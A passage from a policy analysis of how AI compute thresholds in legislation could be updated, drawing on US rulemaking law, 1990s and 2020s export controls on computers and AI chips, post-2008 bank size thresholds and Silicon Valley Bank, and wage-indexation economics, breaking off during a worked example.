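The FRONTIER Act would require a US agency to set a new threshold through the usual notice-and-comment procedure, in which the agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, responds to them and then publishes the final regulation. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) cites estimates of six months to more than four years for this process. The Department of Transportation takes 1.5 years on average and the Food and Drug Administration 3.5 years, though minor changes may be quicker. Review by a White House office typically adds several months for economically significant regulations.

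If a change to the compute threshold took 18 months and then had to wait another 180 days, the whole process would last about two years. At the usual rate, the largest training run would grow 25-fold in that time, so a threshold chosen at the start would cover a very different group of models by the end.

Agencies can skip some or all of these steps for "good cause". In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule that restricted sales of advanced chips to China. *Riverbend Farms*, a 1992 case, involved regulators who had set weekly limits on the volume of farm products sold for decades without the normal notice, because they could not predict markets and weather a month ahead. An agency might make a similar argument after a sudden jump in AI capability, but the argument would be much weaker for gradual drift that officials had watched for years.

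Congress can also speed up the process by statute, for example by letting a regulation take effect before the agency considers comments. A legal definition can also be tied to a standard that experts keep up to date. An agency that does this in a regulation must name a particular version, so later versions have no effect until the agency amends the regulation. Congress, however, can adopt future versions in advance, as in the federal definition of a drug, which refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a reference work on medicines, including its later editions.

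Courts also no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A doctrine known as *Chevron* deference required them to do so until 2024, when the Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright*. An agency's reading now prevails only if it persuades the court.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute about the term "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the term covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers objected that motors above 1 horsepower were not small, but a court found the statute unclear and deferred to the department. Today the court would decide for itself which reading of the statute was better.

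The same would happen with an unclear term in an AI law. If the Under Secretary could not lower the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold, they could try to get around this limit by interpreting training compute to include compute used to produce synthetic data. That would cover some models just below the threshold, but a court would not have to defer to the interpretation.

*Loper Bright* does not prevent Congress from explicitly authorizing an agency to define a term or change a number, but two other doctrines limit such delegation. The nondelegation doctrine requires the statute to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is usually easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes for failing it, both in 1935, but some justices want a stricter one. The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress for an agency to decide matters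 of great economic or political significance.

The FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds is in a strong position under both doctrines, because the bill states it plainly and gives criteria for using it. A broad power to decide which AI models are dangerous would be easier to challenge. But if training compute stops being a useful proxy for danger, an official who can change only the compute threshold cannot switch to a better measure.

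### Safeguards against overreach

In LawAI's comments to California's working group, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) name three main obstacles to updating thresholds. One is the fear that an agency will expand a law far beyond its original purpose. The others are that sudden changes disrupt companies' plans and that state agencies may lack the expertise to choose a good number.

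Arnold and Bernardo suggest preventing overreach with a clause that states the law's purpose and restricts future updates to those that serve it. Their sample wording lets an agency extend a law only to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain or that substantially increase a particular risk. An agency could cover a small model that helps people make biological weapons, but could not use the same law to regulate ordinary chatbots. To reduce surprises, they recommend regular reviews, consistent timelines, public comment and published criteria. They also want the agency to have enough staff and expertise to make urgent changes between reviews.

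The FRONTIER Act already has several of these safeguards, including a statement of which models its thresholds should cover, regular reviews and public comment. Courts would also no longer defer to an agency that stretched the statute's terms. These protections make the ban on lowering thresholds less useful than it first seems. A skeptic could reply that a lawsuit takes years, during which a startup must either comply or risk a fine. A minimum level written into the statute would address that concern with fewer drawbacks than a complete ban on reductions.

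Arnold and Bernardo also suggest exempting individual models from some duties, for instance if a model has been in use for months without contributing to the risk in question. This would relieve much of the pressure to raise the threshold for everyone. The EU's rebuttal procedure is similar, but exemptions under LawAI's proposal could be based on a model's record after release, which a developer does not yet have when it first notifies the Commission.

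The Center for Data Innovation would replace the compute threshold with a definition based on dangerous capabilities. It wants Congress to direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write this definition in consultation with companies and keep it up to date. The law would then cover efficient, dangerous models and exempt harmless large ones.

The proposal does not specify how a new version of the definition would become law. If another agency had to adopt each version by regulation, the definition would change no faster than a compute threshold does now. Congress could avoid the delay by adopting future versions in advance, as it does with the Pharmacopoeia. But then a change in a testing method could immediately alter many companies' duties, so the statute would need a notice period and a way to appeal. Developers would also lose much of their advance notice, unless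 a compute threshold remained as a first filter.

### Coverage by name or by order

A rule can also work without a numerical threshold. Under US chemicals law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances already made in the country, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs clearance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that an AI law could similarly distinguish unfamiliar models from familiar ones. A model would leave the frontier category once regulators understood its abilities and risks, however much compute its developer had used. Deciding whether a new model is unfamiliar enough to qualify is difficult, since nearly every release differs somewhat from the last.

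The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, applies to named companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A jump in compute or revenue cannot add a company to this group or remove one. Because the commitments are voluntary, a new laboratory could overtake all six and remain outside the accord until it chose to sign.

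The government has also acted against particular models by order. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The government let Anthropic restore them on July 1, 19 days later, which is less than the usual wait before a new regulation takes effect.

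An order like this can cover a dangerous model regardless of its training compute, which the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could not do. But it gives other developers no threshold to check before they pay for training. An executive order that same month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to top models, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that, as of early November, officials were still withholding information about how that framework worked.

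## Export controls on computers and size limits for banks: lines reset by decision

US officials have reset numerical thresholds by judgment in two other fields where the measured quantity can grow quickly. They have limited exports of fast computers for decades, and since 2010 they have applied stricter rules to banks above a certain size. The export limits are the closest precedent for AI compute thresholds because they also used arithmetic operations as a proxy for danger.

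### Export limits in the 1990s

A computer that simulates airflow for a car maker can do the same for a missile designer. The United States therefore requires a license to sell fast computers to certain countries. In the 1990s it set the limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a speed calculated from a machine's hardware rather than a total like training compute.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in tier 1 could buy any computer without a license, and tier 2 countries could buy machines of up to 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there needed a license for machines above 7,000 MTOPS, and military buyers needed one for machines above 2,000. The rules essentially prohibited sales to tier 4 countries such as Iran and Iraq.

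In November 1997, Congress also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any tier 3 buyer. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a license. The President could raise this notice threshold only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover the supply of similar computers from other countries, their military uses and the effect of those uses on national security.

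The table shows the license limits for tier 3 countries.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Wait before the notice threshold rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 180 days |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 180 days |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 180 days |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 60 days |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 60 days |

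The limits did not change for three and a half years and then rose five times in 30 months. Over the whole period the civilian limit rose 27-fold and the military limit 95-fold. Computer makers pressed for these increases, repeatedly urging officials to take faster machines into account, according to *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report.

Officials could change the limits quickly when Congress did not make them wait. Export rules count as a foreign affairs function, so the department can skip the usual public comment period. The higher civilian limit of July 1999 took effect within about a week. In the same rule, *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), the Bureau of Export Administration promised to review the tier 2 limit in six months and said it expected to raise the limit to between 32,000 and 36,000 MTOPS. This gave exporters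 half a year's notice of the likely range. The new limit, announced the following February, was 33,000.

### The desktop computers of 1999

By October 1999, ordinary desktop processors had passed the 2,000 MTOPS threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit agency, put Motorola's 400-megahertz G4 at 2,469 MTOPS and AMD's Athlon at 2,130. Intel's fastest Pentium III was still below the threshold, at 1,710.

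Even the entry-level model of Apple's new Power Mac G4 was over the threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported that Apple would not know until late January at the earliest whether the machine would be cleared.

The government had already announced in July that it would raise the threshold to 6,500 MTOPS, because it considered slower computers too widely available to control. But exporters had to follow the old threshold until the 180-day wait ended on January 23, 2000.

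A civilian buyer in a tier 3 country could still get a G4 without a license if no agency objected to the exporter's notice, so press accounts overstated the rule when they called it an export ban. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 computers for export to such countries, and only 141 required a license. The notices were still a serious nuisance for a consumer product, because Congress had designed the procedure for a few expensive machines whose buyers officials could look up one by one.

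### What the auditors found

GAO repeatedly criticized the government's reasons for raising the threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 change relied on a Stanford University study with too little evidence for its claim that the spread of such computers could no longer be controlled. The President's July 1999 report to Congress discussed the economic importance of the American computer industry but omitted the legally required assessment of the effect on national security.

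In *Export Controls*, his testimony to senators for GAO, Johnson (2000) said that officials had based the limits on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, not on actual sales. He added that under the new limits, the Russian and Chinese militaries had been able since January 2000 to buy computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS without a license. Engineers had used computers of that speed to design the Joint Strike Fighter, an American warplane.

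The January 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, in August 2001. Five months later the President announced that the limit would more than double. In its report to Congress, the government predicted that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which would run at about 190,000 MTOPS. When GAO's auditors contacted the ten companies for *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was making such a server, and some of the others had no plans to make one.

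Manufacturers did not seem to be losing many sales to existing licensing either. In 2001 the Commerce Department received only 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and it approved all but one. Defense officials told the auditors that they had chosen 190,000 MTOPS based on the market and what they thought they could control, rather than on what foreign militaries could do with such machines.

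The State Department replied that the limits no longer worked, because buyers could link many slower computers into a cluster. GAO had made much the same point in *Export Controls* (2000), which reported clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, built from parts that anyone could buy, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. But clusters of 70,000 are a poor argument for a limit of 190,000. Clusters are also harder to run than a single fast machine, and a Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that the two were not comparable in capability.

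GAO also worried about cooperation with allies. The United States coordinates its limits with other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export-control group. The other members still had a limit of 28,000 when the United States raised its limit to 190,000 on its own, and State Department officials feared that this would make later agreements harder. The other members nevertheless agreed to 190,000 that December (Bureau of Industry and Security, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003).

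### A new unit in 2006

By 2000, government experts and computer companies agreed that MTOPS was a poor measure of what a computer could do. It counted simple operations that even cheap chips could do quickly, so it overstated some machines' scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. It also understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and were especially useful for military work.

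Replacing MTOPS took more than five years. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2002 that dropping it would require a change in the law. The Defense and Energy departments assessed the options in 2004, the United States proposed a new formula to its Wassenaar partners in April 2005, and they accepted it that December. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put it into effect in April 2006.

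The new measure is a computer's peak speed on high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75. A non-vector machine with a peak speed of 2 trillion operations a second therefore scored 0.6 and needed no license under this limit, while a vector machine of the same speed scored 1.8 and needed one.

The change of unit also loosened the controls. Every computer at or below the old limit was below the new one, and so were some that had been above the old limit. The bureau expected license applications for fast computers to fall by about 90%, but the licensing system already covered so little that this meant only six fewer applications in six months.

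While converting the numbers, officials found an outdated exemption that had been "repeatedly overlooked". The rules required the government to notify Congress before licensing certain sales to countries that supported terrorism, but exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS. Once the main limit passed that figure in the 1990s, the exemption no longer applied to any computer that needed a license. Officials had since raised the main limit several times without updating the exemption.

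None of the seven changes that GAO counted between 1993 and 2002 made the limits stricter, and neither did the new unit. Officials changed every threshold except the 6 MTOPS limit for tier 4 countries, which was roughly the speed of an Intel 386 chip from the 1980s. They had no reason to update that limit because they wanted it to cover nearly every computer.

### AI chips designed to fit under the limits

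Export limits began to tighten when their target became AI. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a license only if it exceeded limits on both its computing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips.

The measure of performance multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100, at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, scored 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. It also exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the other limit. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but did not need a license because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

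French firms that stop at 49 employees give up some growth to avoid a rule. Nvidia gave up much less by slowing its chips' connections, because this does little harm to many uses of a chip. A chip designer also knows a product's exact specifications years before anyone measures them, so it can place the product just below a limit.

The government closed this gap a year later. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) dropped the limit on connection speed, which Nvidia had designed its Chinese products around. According to Mondaq, a data-center chip needed a license under the new rule if its performance was at least 4,800, or if its performance was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92.

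Performance density is a chip's performance divided by its area in square millimeters. A chip with a performance of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of 6.7, so it needs a license. If the designer spreads the same performance over 700 square millimeters, the density falls to 2.9 and the chip needs no license, but it costs more to make. Officials added this test to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Two decades earlier, buyers had gotten around the MTOPS limits in much the same way, by linking smaller computers into clusters.

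Removing the connection-speed condition was enough to capture the A800, because the chip's performance was already above 4,800. Export Compliance Daily, however, reported officials as saying that the density test would capture it.

The 2023 rule also required exporters to notify the government before selling China chips just below the main limits. Officials then had 25 days to decide whether to require a license. The procedure resembles the one Congress created in 1997, but the new rule exempted most consumer chips, which avoided a repeat of the Power Mac's being caught by export limits. Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit under this second threshold too. The chip had a performance of 2,368, and one part of the notice band began at 2,400.

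### The limits in December 2026

The government changed its chip rules twice more in 2026, once in each direction.

| Rule | Limit | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Performance of 4,800, or of 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Requires a license for China and certain other countries |
| January 2026 | Performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second | Lets officials consider licenses for China case by case |
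| November 2026 | Total performance above 12 million provided to companies based in China and certain other countries | Requires a license for chips used in the data center |

The January rule kept the license requirement but made licenses easier to get, since officials had previously presumed they would refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as qualifying chips. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders, and an independent laboratory must check the chips. The rule also sets a relative threshold by capping shipments of a product to China at half the number shipped to American customers.

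President Trump had announced this policy on December 8, 2025, along with a 25% fee for the government, according to JD Supra. The rule followed less than six weeks later. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", which was also the usual argument for raising the MTOPS limits.

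Limits on individual chips could not stop Chinese companies from renting time on restricted chips in data centers abroad. The November rule addresses this gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The government made it public only a few days before it took effect on November 19.

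Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit of 12 million applies to a single data center or to several that work together as one. An operator therefore can't avoid it just by dividing its chips among linked buildings. About 2,400 A100s would reach the limit, as would about 570 chips with a performance of 21,000 each. As chips improve, fewer of them will be needed to reach the limit unless officials raise it.

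### How AI models differ from exported computers

The main reason for raising the old export limits on computers was that foreign buyers could get similar machines elsewhere. An export control achieves nothing if the buyer goes to another seller. Availability elsewhere matters less for a law that makes developers test their models, because even if ten companies offer equally capable models, testing each one can still uncover a dangerous flaw. The fact that many models have passed an AI threshold is therefore a weaker reason to raise it.

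Export officials also had better information than an AI regulator is likely to have. Chip and computer makers advertise their products' speeds, while many AI developers keep their training compute secret. GAO tested the government's forecast in 2002 by looking at what ten companies were selling. Nobody could do the same for a claim that ten companies were about to train models above 10^27 operations, unless the law required those companies to disclose their plans.

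Export officials could tighten the chip rules within a year because they had the legal authority to lower limits, change the unit and skip public comment. The FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary none of these powers over the compute threshold, so Congress would have to write any equivalent of the 2023 rule.

### The $50 billion line for banks

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress wanted closer supervision of banks whose failure could damage the wider economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter standards to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. They had to take regular stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe recession, and write plans for winding down in an orderly way if they failed. Congress did not index the $50 billion threshold, but the Act let regulators raise it, though not lower it, for some of these standards, much as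 the FRONTIER Act would.

Midsize banks soon argued that the line was too low. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked a Senate committee in 2015 to raise it. His bank then had about $40 billion in assets and was growing toward the line.

Congress agreed in 2018, eight years after it set the original figure. The new law raised the general threshold to $250 billion and immediately freed banks with less than $100 billion from most of the stricter standards. The Federal Reserve could still apply the standards to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion if it judged this necessary. In 2019 it adopted lighter rules for most of this middle group, with stress tests every two years instead of every year.

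### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology startups and their investors. When investment in startups surged during the pandemic, the bank's assets rose from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. It invested much of the new money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Regulators closed the bank on March 10, 2023, after a run by depositors.

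The size lines took time to reflect this growth because they applied to a bank's average assets over the last four quarters. The bank ended the first three quarters of 2020 with roughly $75 billion, $86 billion and $97 billion in assets, and ended the year with about $116 billion. The average was about $93 billion, still below the $100 billion line. It passed the line in the first half of 2021, when the bank's actual assets were already above $140 billion.

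The bank then had transition periods before it had to meet the new standards. Because of these and the two-year cycle of stress tests, it would not have taken its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. It failed before then, after more than two years above $100 billion.

Such delays do little harm when a bank grows by perhaps 10% a year, because a four-quarter average is then only a few percent below its current size. But a bank that was growing more than 70% a year tripled in size in less time than the combined delays lasted.

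The Federal Reserve published a review of the failure seven weeks later. It concluded that the changes after 2018 had given the bank lower capital and liquidity requirements, and that higher ones "would likely have bolstered the resilience" of the bank but might not have prevented its failure (quoted in regreport.info, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

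### Threshold or supervision?

The first three of the review's four main findings concern people rather than thresholds. The Federal Reserve (2023) listed first the failures of the bank's board and managers. It then acknowledged that its supervisors had not fully recognized how vulnerable the bank was becoming and had not done enough about the weaknesses they found. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

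Only the fourth finding blamed the 2018 law and how the Federal Reserve had carried it out, and part of that criticism was about a less assertive style of supervision. The blogger bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called the review's most interesting conclusions its "most nebulous". Changes in regulators' attitudes are much harder to document than changes in capital rules.

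*A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, accepts the findings about managers and supervisors but rejects the blame placed on the 2018 law. It blames inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases instead. Earlier stress tests also may not have saved the bank, because the main scenario for 2022 assumed a deep recession with very low interest rates, and the bank's greatest weakness was its exposure to rising rates.

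The evidence suggests that supervision was the larger failure. Supervisors had already identified serious problems at the bank and could have insisted that the bank fix them before it crossed another size line. But the line also affected how much attention the bank received, because crossing it moved the bank from the Federal Reserve's supervisory group for regional banks to its group for large banks. The bank therefore got a new team along with new rules when it most needed supervisors who knew it well.

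In July 2023 regulators proposed stricter capital requirements for all banks with at least $100 billion in assets, but they did not adopt the proposal in that form. As with export controls on computers before 2022, the changes that took effect mostly loosened the rules.

### Linking bank thresholds to national output

By 2025 the debate had turned to indexing the thresholds. That November, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted a rule tying some of its smaller thresholds to consumer prices. In December, Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, introduced H.R. 6553, which would link the larger thresholds to national output. The House Financial Services Committee reported an amended version of the bill in February 2026.

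The U.S. House of Representatives' *TIER Act of 2025* (2025) would first raise the $250 billion threshold to $370 billion and the $100 billion threshold to $150 billion. Both increases are about 50%, close to the growth of US output in current dollars since 2018. Starting in 2031, the Federal Reserve would raise the thresholds every five years in proportion to the growth of output since 2025. Each increase would take effect the following January.

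The bill rounds every large threshold up to the next multiple of $50 billion. If output grows 4% a year from 2025 to 2030, the formula gives $450.2 billion, which becomes $500 billion. If it grows 3.9%, the formula gives $448 billion, which becomes $450 billion. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in annual growth could therefore determine whether a bank with $480 billion in assets faces the stricter rules. Rounding to the nearest multiple would remove the upward bias, but a small difference in growth could still move the threshold by $50 billion.

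The wording also allows a larger mistake. Every adjustment compares current output with output in 2025, so the Federal Reserve should apply the resulting ratio to the original $370 billion. With 4% growth, the threshold calculated in 2036 would then be $550 billion. If the Federal Reserve instead applied the ratio to the $500 billion already in force, it would count the first five years of growth twice and arrive at $750 billion. Using the original amount is the more sensible reading, but the bill only requires the Federal Reserve to "increase the thresholds". The Social Security formula of 1972 double-counted inflation in a similar way, so Congress has good reason to state the starting amount.

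Indexing the line would have made little difference to Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's assets roughly tripled in two years, while a line indexed to output growing 5% a year would have risen about 10%. The one-time increase would matter more for a similar bank today. With a $150 billion line, the Federal Reserve could not apply the stricter standards to a bank with $116 billion in assets until the bank had grown by about 29%.

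### How AI developers differ from banks

A bank below the size thresholds still has capital requirements, deposit insurance and regular examinations. Supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank's problems long before its first large-bank stress test. A developer whose models are all below 10^26 operations has no comparable supervisor under the state AI laws. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, nobody may be examining the company, so a delay in applying the rules is more serious than it is for a bank.

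Banks file detailed accounts with regulators every quarter, using standard definitions of their assets. Regulators could therefore watch Silicon Valley Bank grow almost as it happened, but the rules about what to do next delayed their response. An AI regulator may first have to discover that a developer has crossed the threshold.

The case for averaging is weaker for compute than for bank assets. A bank's assets can rise in one quarter and fall in the next, so regulators have reason to wait to see whether growth lasts. The compute used to train a model never falls, so a compute threshold can apply as soon as the training run crosses it.

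## Automatic adjustment and reset by decision compared under a sudden jump

Formulas and official decisions have both produced badly placed thresholds for taxes, computers and banks. The case for each method depends on assumptions that hold only in some conditions, and those assumptions are more likely to fail in a sudden jump than in gradual drift.

### The case for a formula

The argument for automatic adjustment has three premises:

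1. Training compute and revenue change faster than lawmakers and agencies can act.
2. The formula uses an index that follows what the law is meant to control.
3. Companies and regulators benefit from knowing how the threshold will move.

Law is usually slow to change, but much of the delay comes from procedures that lawmakers chose. In July 1999 the Commerce Department put a higher limit on computer exports into effect within about a week, because it could skip public comment. The delay is therefore a reason to give someone the power to change a threshold quickly, as well as a reason to adjust it by formula. Some formulas are also slow. If the largest training run grew 30-fold overnight, a threshold that rises fourfold a year would take about two and a half years to rise 30-fold.

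The premise about the index is the weakest. If lawmakers want the threshold to fall as training methods improve, they need a rate of improvement, and estimates differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that put it at roughly two- to sixfold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3- to 60-fold. Using the second range, a threshold of 10^26 operations would fall after two years to 1.1×10^25 at the slowest rate and 2.8×10^22 at the fastest. The lower threshold would cover a great many harmless models.

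Better data may not narrow the range much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for improvement by finding models that matched earlier ones with less compute or did better with the same amount. With compute held constant, the yearly gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale, with a median of about 0.4. The paper warns that a careless version of the method could take two models released a month apart, the second five times as efficient as the first, and project that difference over twelve months to report a yearly improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

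Experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that the measured gain from a better method depends on the size of the model and on which older method is used for comparison. Some methods help more at larger scale, so much of the apparently steady progress in methods may have come from companies training larger models. An efficiency index based on the biggest models would then exaggerate how much a small developer had gained. It would also keep lowering the threshold on schedule even if training runs stopped growing and the gains slowed as a result.

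The size of the largest training run is easier to estimate, but it measures the industry's ambitions more directly than danger. A formula based on a forecast of that size can also fail quickly. Suppose a regulator had set the threshold at a tenth of Grok-3's compute in February 2025 and raised it fourfold a year. The largest runs barely grew after that, so by July 2026 the threshold would have been about 3.3×10^26 operations, two-thirds of the largest run Epoch AI knew of, and almost every model would have been below it.

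Predictability is valuable, particularly to a company deciding whether to pay for a training run, but the formulas that give the most notice respond least to a jump. Anyone can calculate where a threshold that rises fourfold a year will be in 2029, but not where a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run will be, because that depends on what a rival is training in secret.

A relative threshold may not give regulators a predictable workload either. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, but Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 have from 3 to 56 models within a factor of ten of the largest, a 19-fold range. The number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP varies less across the same scenarios, roughly ninefold, though the counts are much larger.

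### The case for a decision

The argument for leaving changes to officials or legislators also needs three premises:

1. No index separates harmless growth from added danger.
2. A mistaken formula can stay in force for years.
3. Officials can recognize added danger and will act on it in time.

The premise about indices holds for every index now available. A training run 30 times larger might produce a model with dangerous new abilities or an expensive one that is little better than its predecessors, and the operation count would be the same in both cases. Capability tests can help distinguish these outcomes, but only once there is a model to test.

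Formulas can stay wrong for years. The Social Security formula that counted inflation twice lasted from 1972 to 1977. But thresholds that change only by decision have stayed out of date for longer. Congress has not changed the income thresholds for taxing Social Security benefits since setting them in 1983 and 1993. The main difference is that a formula's error can grow while everyone assumes the formula is working, whereas people can see that a fixed number is old.

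The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the evidence for it is poor. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper, recommends giving regulators the power to revise compute thresholds quickly, but acknowledges that this does not settle how an expert panel would choose the new number. It also rejects capability tests as the main threshold because they cannot account for every risk. Officials would therefore have much the same incomplete evidence as the people who write formulas, but officials can weigh several kinds of evidence and change their minds.

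They also need time and staff. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models above the EU threshold, or about two per person, although some of those models may never reach the European market. A unit that busy has little time to reconsider the threshold, even though a higher one would reduce its work.

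### What economists learned from indexed wages

In the 1970s, economists studied a similar choice about wages. A wage contract, like a statute, sets terms before anyone knows what will happen. It can set pay as a fixed amount of money or tie it to a price index. Gray (1976), in *Wage indexation*, and Fischer (1977), in *Wage indexation and macroeconomic stability*, asked which kind of contract keeps the economy steadier.

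The effect of automatic adjustment depends on the kind of shock. A nominal shock, such as a central bank creating more money than people expected, changes amounts of money but not what the economy can produce. A real shock, such as a failed harvest, changes what the economy can produce. Indexing wages stabilizes output after nominal shocks and destabilizes it after real ones, as Jadresic (1996) summarizes the result in *Wage Indexation and Macroeconomic Stability*.

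Fischer (1981), in *Indexing and Inflation*, sets out a simple model of this. If wage demands stay the same, the percentage change in output is

(1 − θ) × N + θ × S, where θ = 1 / (1 + γ(1 − δ)).

N is the unexpected change in spending, in money terms. S is the change in what firms would produce if the ratio of wages to prices stayed the same. δ is the share of unexpected inflation that contracts add to wages, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). γ is how strongly output responds when wages fall relative to prices. The table shows the results for γ = 1.

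| | Spending rises 10% | Supply falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wages fixed in money | Output rises 5% | Output falls 5% |
| Wages fully indexed | No change in output | Output falls 10% |

When spending and prices rise but wages do not, labor becomes cheaper in real terms and firms expand. If wages are indexed, they rise with prices, so firms have no reason to change their plans. Prices also rise after a failed harvest, but then firms can afford to keep their workers only if real wages fall. Indexing prevents that fall, so firms cut more jobs than they would without it.

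*Optimal Wage Indexation, Monetary Policy and the Exchange Rate Regime* (1989) explains that the best degree of wage indexation depends on which kind of shock is more common. Danziger (1981), in *On Optimal Wage Indexation When Shocks Are Real*, shows that after real shocks the best degree can lie outside the range from 0 to 1. It can even be negative, meaning that wages should fall as prices rise. Jadresic points out that actual contracts use past inflation. With that delay, indexing tends to make output less stable after either kind of shock.

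Fischer's model implies that indexing makes prices rise further after an inflationary shock, but he compared 40 countries after the oil price rise of 1974 and found no such effect in general. Prices did react more in countries that had indexed government bonds.

For an AI threshold, a change in the measured quantity that leaves the danger unchanged is the closest equivalent to a nominal shock. Examples are general inflation for a revenue test and a new counting method for a compute test. An index that rises with the measurements keeps the same companies covered. A more efficient training method is closer to a real shock, because it changes what a given amount of compute can do. An index based on the size of training runs would then leave the threshold where it was, or raise it if companies used the saved compute to train even larger models. But the right threshold may fall while the largest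 run grows, which is similar to Danziger's negative indexation.

The comparison has limits. The economists wanted steady output and treated a rise as just as bad as an equal fall, while a regulator may consider missing one dangerous model much worse than covering several harmless ones. A larger training run also doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it changes the measured quantity and usually the capability too.

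### Five rules and three shocks

A worked example can show how long different rules would stay wrong. It compares a threshold fixed at 10^26, one that rises fourfold a year, one set at a tenth of the largest run, one that officials can only raise, and one that they can move either way. Under the last rule, officials can also designate individual models below the threshold. The example makes these assumptions:

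- On January 1, 2027, the largest training run is 10^27 operations, the higher of the published estimates, and all five thresholds are 10^26.
- There are three developers. The leader trains models with 10^27 operations, the follower with 3×10^26 and the small developer with 5×10^25. Apart from the shock, neither these amounts nor the training methods change.
- A model is dangerous if it can do at least as much as 10^26 operations could achieve on that date. The law should therefore cover the leader and the follower at the start, but not the small developer.
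- The shock comes on January 2, just after every scheduled update. The fourfold increase happens each January 1, and the relative threshold changes every quarter.
- Officials hold both kinds of review every two years, next in January 2029, and a new threshold applies six months later. They need three months to find and designate a dangerous model.
- Officials know every developer's compute and judge the danger correctly. All developers adopt a new training method at once.
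- Each threshold applies to models already in use as well as new ones, and the example ends after 36 months.

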